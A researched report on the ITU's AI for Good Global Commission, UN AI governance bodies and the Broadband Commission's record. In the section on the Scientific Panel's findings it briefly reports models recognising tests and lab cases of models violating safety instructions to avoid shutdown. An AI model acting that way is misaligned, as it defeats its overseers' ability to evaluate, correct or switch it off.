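# The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission: Its Announcement, Members and Mandate, July 2026

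## The ITU and the United Nations' AI bodies before July 2026

The AI for Good Global Commission is an advisory body on artificial intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' agency for digital technologies, announced it on 2 July 2026 together with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Its 44 founding members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and technology executives, and their task is to find practical ways to build trust in AI. The ITU modelled it on the older Broadband Commission. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) treat the commission as one of several signs that company leaders now join governments in international talks on AI, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution.

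In the same week as the commission's announcement, a UN scientific panel on AI published its first report, on 1 July, and a UN forum on AI governance open to every member state held its first meeting, on 6 and 7 July. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the forum, while the ITU set up the commission.

### The ITU and its summit

Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to set common rules for telegraph lines that crossed their borders, and it is now the oldest UN agency. The ITU, based in Geneva, allocates radio spectrum and satellite orbits, develops technical standards for networks and devices, and works to bring people online. By the ITU's count, 2.2 billion people, most of them in developing countries, still have no internet connection.

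The agency's power varies widely across these jobs. A treaty, the Radio Regulations, governs the use of spectrum because neighbouring countries that transmit on the same frequency will interfere with each other's signals. The ITU also publishes more than 300 standards a year. These are voluntary unless a government writes them into national law, but manufacturers follow them so that their equipment works with everyone else's. On connectivity, the agency mostly collects statistics, runs projects with partners and tries to persuade governments and companies to spend money. Its AI work so far has consisted of standards and persuasion, and it has no power to regulate AI companies.

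Every UN member state has belonged to the ITU since Palau joined in September 2024, according to the trade publication PolicyTracker. The Vatican brings the total to 194. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations are also members, which is unusual for a UN agency, though only governments elect its leaders. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, has been Secretary-General since 2023. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reported that she won a second term in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes and no challenger. The United States sponsored her candidacy.

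The ITU held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017 to promote the use of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set themselves for 2030. The 2025 summit drew more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries, and 53 UN bodies helped to organise it, according to the ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). The statement came out of the AI Governance Dialogue, a day of talks at the summit among ministers, officials and others. This was separate from the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly had not yet set up. By 2026 the summit's programme covered the security of AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves, using software tools), methods of testing models, deepfakes and the energy demand of data centres.

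### Where the multistakeholder idea comes from

In ordinary UN diplomacy, governments negotiate and everyone else lobbies from outside the talks. A multistakeholder process gives business, academics, engineers and civil society (non-governmental, non-commercial groups such as charities and rights organisations) a place in the discussion. The UN's version of this approach goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, with the ITU as lead organiser.

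The governments at WSIS disagreed about who should run the internet. Private companies and volunteer engineering bodies already did most of the work of running it, and a number of states wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. In Tunis, the governments agreed to define internet governance as something that governments, the private sector and civil society do together, "in their respective roles". They also asked for a yearly Internet Governance Forum, which has no power to make decisions.

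That formula left open the hard questions of who picks the participants from business or civil society and how far a company should shape a discussion about rules for its own products. Governments have still kept the model. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of WSIS and reaffirmed the annual WSIS Forum as the main multistakeholder venue for follow-up work. Tanner and colleagues note that the Assembly did so by consensus. The ITU organises the forum in Geneva with three other UN bodies.

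### A panel for evidence, a dialogue for governments

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the scientific panel directly to one of that body's recommendations. Governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, where they agreed to create the panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The compact is a set of political commitments on digital technology, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future.

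Negotiating the details took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, and Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus behind it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their terms. They write one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.

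The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and other stakeholders attend, and the co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The Assembly confined both bodies to civilian AI and gave them no new budget, so they depend on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which must be made public. It also left their renewal to a later review of the Compact. Participants at the Brookings meeting in July 2026 pointed out that the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

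More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 places. The ITU reviewed the candidates with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and the UN's digital office, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The consensus of the previous August ended when the list came before the General Assembly in February 2026. The American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. About seventy states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian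 expert on it, citing his links to a state-owned bank.

Most of the Panel's 40 members are academics, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Benioff's Salesforce. The Panel's independence therefore depends more on disclosure and its members' personal standing than on distance from the industry.

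### The Panel's first findings

The Panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. The Panel's members declared a broad consensus, but the Panel did not ask each member to endorse every point.

The Panel's central conclusion was that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The tests are also becoming less useful, since models may have memorised published answers, score close to the maximum on more and more benchmarks, and can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. AI developers design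 most of the safety evaluations of their own products and choose most of what government experts see. The Panel judged that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Its members found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and cited laboratory cases in which models violated safety instructions to avoid being switched off.

This creates what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late to act on it.

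The report also finds that AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so companies make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Panel therefore treats the "AI divide" as a matter of capacity as well as access. A country can use foreign models everywhere and still have no practical control over their standards or safeguards. A programme that measures success by the number of people it connects would miss this lack of control.

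The Panel qualified its examples of AI's benefits. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and thousands of patients kept their sight, but a care network already existed to treat those who needed it. The harms the Panel documented include the rapid spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and chatbots that agree with distressed users whatever they say, a tendency the members linked to several deaths. The evidence on employment is mixed. Employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Most of the research comes from rich, English-speaking settings, as the Panel acknowledged, so it is a weaker guide for the countries the UN most wants to help.

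### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report in Geneva on 6 July, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat. Guterres said at the event that 193 nations were taking part. The Dialogue's co-chairs later counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

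The four priorities came from Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*:

- **Safety.** Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking their risks. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test for risks to children before release, keep their systems from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human being.
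- **Red lines.** AI must not strip away human rights, and in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing a person must decide and answer for the result.
- **Capacity.** More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and exchange network, and Guterres promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.
- **Transparency.** This meant the environmental footprint of AI. Companies should disclose their use of carbon, water and land, and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

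The Global Dialogue cannot enforce these appeals. Guterres also included the ITU's summit and "its initiatives" in the same "integrated UN effort". This gave the new commission a place in the UN's plans, but no authority from the General Assembly.

The consultations before the meeting had shown disagreement over priorities. Among the groups that sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building highest, while most of the others put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs' summary, published in September, did not rank one above the other. It reported convergence on AI's promise, the divides between countries, human rights, the protection of children, and the need for cooperation, all stated so generally that few governments would object. In *The UN Has Built a Universal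 Forum for AI Governance* (2026), written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij argues that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. The essay looks ahead to the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where the new co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities.

### Washington and Beijing in the summer of 2026

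The US government rejected the project in principle but still sent a delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June the tone had softened slightly. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was still "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies, but described talks with other countries about coordinating on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). At the Global Dialogue, a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Washington put more effort into Pax Silica, its own coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. American support for Bogdan-Martin suggests that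 Washington objects to UN rule-making on AI but not to the ITU itself, which gives it less reason to oppose an advisory body under the ITU.

China backed the UN bodies and also set up its own. Its ambassador in Geneva called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and asked for a focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Ten days later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Guterres attended and called the organization a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

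Some participants at the Brookings meeting dismissed the new organisation as largely for show, saying it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members is hard to reconcile with the ten African founders counted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Not every government treated the American and Chinese groupings as rivals. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later.

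## The Broadband Commission, the model for the new body, 2010 to 2026

The ITU and UNESCO set up the Broadband Commission in May 2010, after Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, called for more work on the Millennium Development Goals, the predecessors of the Sustainable Development Goals. Its job was to make broadband (fast internet access) a higher priority for governments and help extend it to every country. Paul Kagame had co-chaired it for more than fifteen years when the ITU announced the AI commission. Like the AI commission, it could advise and persuade but not make rules, so its record is the best available evidence of what such a body can do.

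The Broadband Commission has since closed. Its targets expired at the end of 2025, and on 20 February 2026 it published a farewell notice under the dates 2010–2025. In the notice, the Commission thanked its members and counted more than 100 publications and 70 policy recommendations, but did not estimate how many people had gained a connection because of them.

### Members, meetings and money

Kagame co-chaired the Broadband Commission throughout with Carlos Slim, the Mexican businessman whose family controls the phone company América Móvil. The heads of the ITU and UNESCO served as vice-chairs, according to the ITU's *Updates on the activities of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development* (2025). The commission had about 50 members at any one time and, by its own count, more than 170 over its lifetime.

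ITU and UNESCO's *The State of Broadband* (2025) lists 47 members of the commission, including the chairs. Nineteen came from telecoms and satellite companies or their trade associations, including Huawei, Verizon, Orange and MTN. Ten led UN bodies, and one led the World Bank's private-investment arm. Only six represented governments or national regulators. The members also included two professors and the heads of a few charities and foundations, such as Beeban Kidron of 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online.

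The full membership met once or twice a year. The October 2011 meeting was the fourth, according to the ITU's *UN Commission sets global broadband targets* (2011). In 2024 the ITU timed the annual meeting to fall just before the UN's Summit of the Future.

Most of the detailed work took place between meetings, in 36 working groups. Each group brought together members and outside experts to study one topic, often for a year or two, and together the groups published more than 300 recommendations. UNESCO, the ITU, the UN Development Programme and the African Union Commission led a group on data governance that started in spring 2024 and issued a toolkit for governments in July 2025. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, co-chaired a group on internet access for small firms.

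The Commission's best-known product was the yearly *State of Broadband* report, which tracked progress towards the targets. Phillippa Biggs wrote the 2025 edition, ITU and UNESCO staff directed and edited it, and members sent in contributions. Most of the statistics came from the ITU, the World Bank and industry. Some of the contributions read like advertising. Vodacom was the only source for a case study on the value of its data bundles, and the Korean operator KT described the success of its AI school. Ericsson's chief technology officer used his page to warn against "a broad approach to regulating AI technology".

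The members also paid for much of the work. From 2021 to 2023 the Broadband Commission listed Huawei, ZTE, Nokia, Verizon, KT, Microsoft, Digicel, Intelsat and Slim himself among its funders, along with the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates. Their money covered the secretariat, working groups, communications and advocacy, but the list doesn't include amounts.

Most of these companies sell network access, equipment or satellite capacity, so they stood to gain from the wider broadband access the Commission promoted. The people who would get a connection also stood to gain, which made agreement fairly easy. AI is a harder case because some steps that might build trust, such as delaying a release or letting outsiders test a system, cost the developers money.

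### The targets and the figures reached

The Broadband Commission set its first four targets in October 2011, with a deadline of 2015. Three were numerical, as its *Global Broadband Targets 2015* shows, and the fourth was for every country to adopt a broadband plan or include broadband in its universal service rules. The Commission added a goal on gender equality in 2013.

The Broadband Commission's *Key Findings* (2015) reported that its first targets, from 2011, "have not been achieved by the target date". The ITU counted 3.2 billion people online that year, well short of the target. ICT Pulse (2015) reported better results on price than on household connections.

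In 2018 the members agreed on seven targets for 2025, which the Broadband Commission's *Achieving the 2025 Advocacy Targets* sets out in full. The results below come from the 2025 *State of Broadband*, the ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025) and the statistics the ITU (2026) released on 3 November.

| Deadline | Target | Figure reached | Met? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 60% of the world's people online | 43% | No | Broadband Commission; ITU |
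| 2015 | 40% of households in developing countries online | 34.1% (projection) | No | Broadband Commission; ICT Pulse |
| 2015 | Broadband for 5% or less of monthly income in developing countries | 111 countries at the end of 2014, about 67 of them developing | In part | Broadband Commission; ICT Pulse |
| 2025 | A funded broadband plan, or broadband in universal-service rules, in every country | 167 countries with a plan or strategy (2024) | No | ITU and UNESCO |
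| 2025 | Basic broadband for under 2% of monthly income in low- and middle-income countries | 54 of these countries, about four in ten (2025) | No | ITU |
| 2025 | 75% of the world's people online | 74% in 2025, 76% in 2026 | A year late | ITU |
| 2025 | 65% online in low- and middle-income countries | 54% (2024), but see below | Probably | ITU and UNESCO |
| 2025 | 35% online in the least developed countries | 35% (2024) | Yes | ITU and UNESCO |
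| 2025 | Basic digital skills for 60% of young people and adults | No global figure | Unknown | ITU and UNESCO |
| 2025 | 40% of the world's people using digital financial services | 64% of people aged 15 and over (2021) | Yes | ITU and UNESCO |
| 2025 | A 50% improvement in small firms' connectivity, sector by sector | No global figure | Unknown | ITU and UNESCO |
| 2025 | Gender equality across all targets | 65% of women and 70% of men online (2024) | No | ITU and UNESCO |

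ITU and UNESCO put internet use in low- and middle-income countries at 54% in 2024, far below the target. They put it at 93% in high-income countries and 68% worldwide. The 54% is probably wrong. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's population, so 54% and 93% would give a world average of only about 60%. The true figure for low- and middle-income countries must have been nearer 63%, and the 54% may describe lower-middle-income countries alone. With the world average at 74% in 2025, the same calculation gives about 70% for low- and middle-income countries, which is above the target.

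The target for digital finance looks easy in hindsight. Four years before the deadline, the World Bank's survey result already came to nearly half of the whole population, even though the survey covers only people aged 15 and over.

There is too little data to tell whether the targets for skills and small firms were met. Depending on the skill, between 22 and 39 countries have usable data, most of them rich, because the surveys are expensive. The small-firm target meant that a sector with 60% of its firms offline in 2018 should have only 30% offline by 2025, but most developing countries do not collect these figures. One survey of 3,325 very small businesses in seven African countries found that about 7% used the internet for business, ranging from 24% in South Africa to 1% in Rwanda.

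The gender gap in internet use narrowed worldwide between 2019 and 2024 but widened in the least developed countries, where women's rate of use fell from 74% of men's to 70%.

### Two per cent of a month's income

The price target shows how much depends on the choice of measure. A country meets it when a basic broadband plan costs under 2% of "monthly GNI per capita", as the ITU (2025) puts it. GNI is gross national income, the total income of a country's residents and businesses. The calculation has three steps:

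1. Find the monthly price of a basic plan, which the ITU calls a basket. For mobile broadband it must include at least 2 gigabytes of data.
2. Divide the country's yearly GNI by its population, and then by twelve.
3. Divide the price by that monthly income.

In an imaginary country with a GNI of $2,400 per person a year, or $200 a month, a basket at $6 a month costs 3% of income and misses the target. To meet it, the price would have to fall below $4, or income would have to rise above $300 a month with the price unchanged. A country can therefore meet the target because operators cut prices or because its economy grew.

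The threshold was 5% until the 2018 revision, so some countries that met the old target missed the new one. Convergencialatina's *The Broadband Commission set seven goals by 2025* (2018) gives the first count under the stricter target. The ITU counts mobile and fixed broadband separately. Its *Measuring digital development* explains that this is partly because a household usually shares a fixed line, while a basic mobile plan serves one person.

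| Year | Countries under 2%, mobile | Countries under 2%, fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 109 of 195 (56%) | 73 of 195 (37%) | Convergencialatina |
| 2023 | 114 of 188 (61%) | 71 of 178 (40%) | Broadband Commission |
| 2025 | 130 of 205 (63%) | 88 of 195 (45%) | ITU |

The number of countries with data changes from year to year, so small changes in the share that met the target mean little. Over seven years that share rose by about seven or eight percentage points for each type of connection. This is slow progress for a target that every developing country was supposed to meet by 2025.

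The published counts do not always agree. ITU and UNESCO reported that 114 of 188 countries met the target for at least one type of connection in 2024, but the ITU's price statistics imply that 124 met it for mobile alone. The figure of 114 matches the Broadband Commission's mobile count for 2023.

The claim of success is a more serious problem. In the introduction to the 2025 report, ITU and UNESCO declared the mobile target achieved "at the global level", but in the conclusions they called it only "close to being achieved". The target applied to low- and middle-income countries, and about six in ten of those still missed it in 2025. Half of all countries had mobile prices below about 1.5% of income, but most of the 130 countries that met the target's threshold were rich ones it had never covered.

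The measure also leaves out the price of a phone. ITU and UNESCO cite a 2020 survey of 70 countries by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a group that campaigns for lower prices. It found that nearly 2.5 billion people lived in countries where the cheapest smartphone cost at least a quarter of an average month's income. GNI per person is also an average, which the incomes of the rich raise. In a very unequal country, a plan priced at 2% of average income may cost most people much more than 2% of their own.

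Prices have continued to fall since the deadline. According to the November 2026 figures, the median cost of a mobile basket dropped to 1.2% of monthly income worldwide, and small island states and landlocked developing countries met the 2% target as groups for the first time. In the least developed countries the median was still 6.1%.

### The claim that it "delivered results"

Kagame defended this record on 8 July 2026, on stage with Marc Benioff at the launch of the AI commission. The Rwandan president said the Broadband Commission "actually delivered results" because "every continent witnessed more connectivity", including Africa. Benioff praised Kagame's experience and said he hoped the AI commission would have a similar impact, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

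Two days later, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker drew the opposite lesson in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). He argued that the Broadband Commission shows the limits of voluntary initiatives, because a quarter of humanity is still offline after 15 years of advocacy.

Both statements are based on sound numbers. In July 2026 the ITU was still using its 2025 estimate of 2.2 billion people offline. In November it revised that estimate to 2.1 billion and put the 2026 figure at 2 billion, or 24% of the world's population. The number of people online has almost doubled since 2015, to 6.3 billion.

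We can't tell from either statement what effect the Broadband Commission had. That would require comparing today's internet use with what it would have been without the commission. If use would have reached 75% in 2026 instead of the actual 76%, the commission brought about 80 million people online, an extraordinary achievement for a small secretariat. If use would have reached 76% anyway, the commission had no effect on internet use. In both cases, Kagame could cite the same rise and Stokel-Walker the same 2 billion people offline.

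The rise has several other explanations. Operators build networks because customers pay for them. In a 2015 statement on that year's results, the ITU itself credited "the market" with connecting the wealthier countries. Phones became cheaper and more useful, and incomes grew.

Many governments had also taken up broadband before the Broadband Commission existed. ITU and UNESCO trace the Commission's origin to the financial crisis of 2007–08, when many countries put broadband into their stimulus plans, already "convinced" that it could help their economies recover. Governments' enthusiasm was therefore partly a cause of the Commission, so it is hard to count as an effect.

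The ITU's price data do not settle the matter either. The ITU (2025) found that countries that meet the 2% target have the highest shares of internet users and much heavier data traffic. But rich countries are likely to meet the target and to have more people online, because high income makes any given price a smaller share of earnings and also pays for schools, electricity and phones, which bring people online whatever the price of data. Low prices plausibly do lead more people to use the internet, but crediting the Broadband Commission would also require evidence that it lowered them.

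A researcher could get better evidence by finding governments that cut a tax on handsets or changed a pricing rule after a working group recommended it, and comparing those countries with similar ones that did not. The 2025 *State of Broadband* makes no such comparison. It tracks whether each indicator moved, and ends with the hope that the Broadband Commission's work "continues to raise awareness", a much more modest claim than Kagame's.

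The target for national plans comes closest to a direct test, because a government can write a plan without waiting for the market. ITU and UNESCO counted 170 countries with a plan in 2022 but only 167 in 2024. The Broadband Commission's website had given a lower figure for 2022, 155, down from 165 in 2021. Some plans had expired without a replacement. ITU and UNESCO explain that many governments now prefer broader digital or AI strategies. That is a fair explanation, but it also suggests that policy fashion influenced governments more than the target did.

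Missing the Broadband Commission's targets had no consequences. The Commission had no fund for building networks and could not penalise a government or an operator that fell behind. The trade site ISPreview called the goals "soft political targets" in *ITU and UNESCO See Steady Progress on Global Broadband Targets* (2018). The Commission eventually set new targets for 2025 after the first deadline passed, and it closed after the 2025 deadline.

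The Broadband Commission can make a better case for the projects it helped to start. The ITU credits it with a part in launching EQUALS, a partnership on women's access to technology, and Giga, an ITU and UNICEF programme to connect schools. The Commission also lists Partner2Connect, an ITU scheme that collects voluntary pledges from companies and governments, among the initiatives that continue to draw on its work. Partner2Connect's total passed $100 billion in July 2026, but this measures pledges rather than spending and can include investments that operators had already planned.

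The Broadband Commission's clearest influence is on how others measure affordability. In November 2026, nine months after the commission's farewell notice, the ITU still used its 2% threshold to sort countries into those with affordable internet access and those without, and called it "widely recognized". A shared threshold lets a campaigner or an opposition politician show that prices in one country are out of line with those in neighbouring countries. The AI commission will find this harder to copy, because there is no agreed unit for trust in AI.

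## The announcement of 2 July 2026 and the mandate

The American news site Axios broke the news of the commission in an exclusive a day before the official announcement. *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* named Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff as co-chairs and gave 8 July as the date of the first meeting. Benioff told the site that AI was "the most profound technological transition in history" and that values had to guide every step of it. He said the meeting would cover AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and speeding up AI's effect on health, education, food security and disaster response.

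Axios also listed policymakers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Nigeria among the members. The official list, published the next day, has members from all of these countries except Saudi Arabia. A Saudi member may have dropped out, or Axios may have made a mistake.

The three founders officially announced the commission in Geneva on 2 July. Their joint press release, Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), contains a short statement from each. Kagame said that technology "is supposed to be a force for good" and asked the members to help reduce inequality, so that more people share in what AI can do. Benioff spoke about economic growth and the trust "required for our shared success". Doreen Bogdan-Martin spoke about cooperation, saying, "No organization can single-handedly put AI at the service of all humanity."

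The statements are compatible, but they give different reasons for having a commission. Benioff treated trust as a condition of commercial success, a natural view for someone who sells AI software to other companies. Kagame did not mention trust. None of the three named a product, a deadline or a sum of money.

Much of the rest of the release is about access. The founders called bridging digital divides "a key focus" and argued that a quarter of the world is cut off from advances in AI because 2.2 billion people are offline. That inference is loose, because internet access alone doesn't determine who benefits from AI. A farmer without a phone may still get better storm warnings from a weather service that uses AI, and someone with a good connection gets little from a chatbot that barely handles their language.

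Some reports date the commission's launch to 8 July. allAfrica, in a story from Rwanda's *New Times*, placed Kagame "at the launch" that day, where he said that success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors. Stokel-Walker wrote that the UN launched the commission after the Global Dialogue. The ITU called the 8 July event the "first meeting" in *From principles to practice* (2026), as did IISD, a research institute that follows sustainable development. The founders had already chosen the commission's leaders, members and purpose when the Global Dialogue opened on 6 July, so the commission was not a result of the Dialogue, though some of the coverage could give that impression.

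### The questions in the Strategic Overview

The closest thing the commission has to a mandate is its *Strategic Overview*, an undated document of under 500 words. The "2022/04" in its web address is only a server folder name. The ITU must have written the text much later, because it refers to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

The ITU says the commission should go beyond dialogue and help find practical ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. This statement of purpose lists trust first and does not mention the 2.2 billion people offline. Commissioners could cite the press release to support spending time on internet access, or the Overview to support spending it on testing AI systems.

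The ITU wants AI systems to be "trusted", but neither document defines trust. The word could mean people's confidence in AI, which advertising can raise, or the reliability that would justify that confidence, which takes engineering and testing.

The first question is about the AI value chain, the series of businesses that runs from chip makers and data centres through model developers to the firms that sell finished products. The commissioners are to study how "people, data, digital applications and AI agents" fit together along it. Salesforce, a co-chair's company, sells products for connecting these, and the foot of the press release describes its business in similar words, as "integrating humans, agents, apps, and data on a trusted, unified platform". Much of the software industry talks this way, so the resemblance does not prove that Salesforce wrote the question.

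In her keynote at the summit on 8 July, *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) described the narrower problem of identifying AI agents. They already buy, sell and act for people in hospitals and banks, but they have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers.

The commissioners will also consider the potential and limits of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), along with access to infrastructure and to reliable data in many languages. Bogdan-Martin gave an example of these limits in her speech. A pregnant woman asks a chatbot in English about her swollen legs, and it warns her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. Another woman asks the same question in Kiswahili, and the chatbot may only tell her not to worry, because AI systems often perform worse in underrepresented languages.

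Although the two women were imaginary, Bogdan-Martin described a real remedy. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a speech recognition system that runs offline on basic devices and tuned it for Kiswahili. Local engineers can close some of these gaps after a model is released, and developers could also test their models in more languages before release. The commission is free to recommend either.

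The ITU uses the phrase "workforce readiness" when it discusses jobs, which puts the burden of adjustment on workers, schools and employers. The phrase does not cover how many jobs AI will remove, on which the Scientific Panel found mixed evidence.

Another topic is the policy choices in "balancing rapid innovation with transparency and accountability". These goals sometimes conflict, as "balancing" implies, because outside testing takes time. But if Benioff is right that success depends on trust, some kinds of transparency should speed up the use of AI. The commission could usefully find out which disclosures slow developers down.

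The ITU also wants to know how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. A competition authority would ask more pointed questions, such as whether a few suppliers can set prices or shut out rivals, and what governments should do about it. The commissioners include senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, who would be discussing their own companies' market power if the commission took up such questions.

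The last question is how growing reliance on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, could affect human judgement, learning and resilience, particularly among the young. Ordinary use can do harm even when nothing visibly goes wrong. For example, a student who lets a chatbot write every essay may get good marks and learn very little. This problem differs from the abuse images and distressed children that António Guterres had in mind when he proposed a child safety pledge.

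### What the Overview leaves out

The ITU included one catch-all topic, how societies should respond to "unintended consequences or negative outcomes". It did not mention loss of human control over AI or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon.

The founders almost certainly knew of these dangers. The Panel had just reported that it knew of no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. On 5 July UN News introduced the Global Dialogue by asking whether AI could benefit everyone without "catastrophic harm" (republished by allAfrica, 2026). Three days later Bogdan-Martin told the summit that agents may soon build other agents with little or no human oversight. She added that some people say the next AI system could be the last that people can control.

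The ITU may have wanted a text that every founding member could accept without argument, or it may have left these dangers to the Panel. The phrase "negative outcomes" is broad enough to cover the dangers if a commissioner raises the subject.

The Overview also does not use the words "safety" or "human rights", or mention AI's use of energy and water. Safety, human rights and the environment were three of Guterres's four priorities at the Global Dialogue. Only his other priority, capacity in poorer countries, has a clear counterpart in the Overview.

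### What the wording commits the commission to

The Strategic Overview describes the commission's mandate in cautious terms. The commission will "help identify" practical pathways and "consider" the strengths and limits of language models. The ITU intends the work to "inform" responses to risks, which leaves the responses to others. The ITU did not use "recommend", which would have obliged the commissioners to agree on a text, or "monitor", which would have obliged them to return to it later.

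It is hard to see how the commission could fail at these tasks. A single discussion of language models would count as considering them. If the commissioners declared that AI agents should be trustworthy, they would, on any reading of the Overview, have helped to identify a pathway. They would meet the same requirement by declaring that from January 2028 every member company will let outside testers examine its agents before release, but a journalist could then check which companies kept the promise.

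The loose wording does not rule out the more ambitious version. The Broadband Commission, for example, did not set its first numerical targets until October 2011, 17 months after its creation. On the same timetable, the AI commission would set its first targets by December 2027.

The ITU expects the commissioners to draw on international data and benchmarks, scientific research and lessons from earlier technologies, including government policies on social media. It also says the work will "complement" the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but the Overview contains no procedure for this. The commissioners have no stated duty to respond to the Panel's reports, and governments at the Dialogue have no stated duty to take up the commission's ideas. ITU staff will probably provide any link, since the agency belongs to the joint secretariat of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

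### Legal basis and leadership

No founding resolution, charter or terms of reference for the commission is public. The ITU's leadership appears to have set it up without a vote by member states. allAfrica called it "an initiative of the United Nations", and Axios reported that the UN was launching it. Both descriptions are fair shorthand because the ITU is a UN agency, but the General Assembly did not create the commission.

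The ITU Council, where 48 governments oversee the agency between its four-yearly conferences, would have been the obvious place for member states to approve the commission. The Council met from 28 April to 8 May 2026, less than two months before the announcement. Its agenda, on the page for the ITU's *Inaugural Plenary Meeting* (2026), has no item on the commission.

Bogdan-Martin gave the Council a long report on the agency's AI work, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (ITU, 2026), which followed an inventory of more than 100 activities. It covers the summit, the Panel, the Dialogue and even an advice service for small farmers in Lesotho, but not the commission. The Council noted the report, and the ITU's (2026) published summary of the session does not mention the commission either.

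Delegates may still have heard about the plan. The ITU's *PROVISIONAL Summary record of the fourth Plenary meeting* (2026), which only people with an ITU account can open, covers the meeting at which they were due to discuss the AI report. The Council's chair in 2026, the Nigerian minister Bosun Tijani, was also a founding member of the commission.

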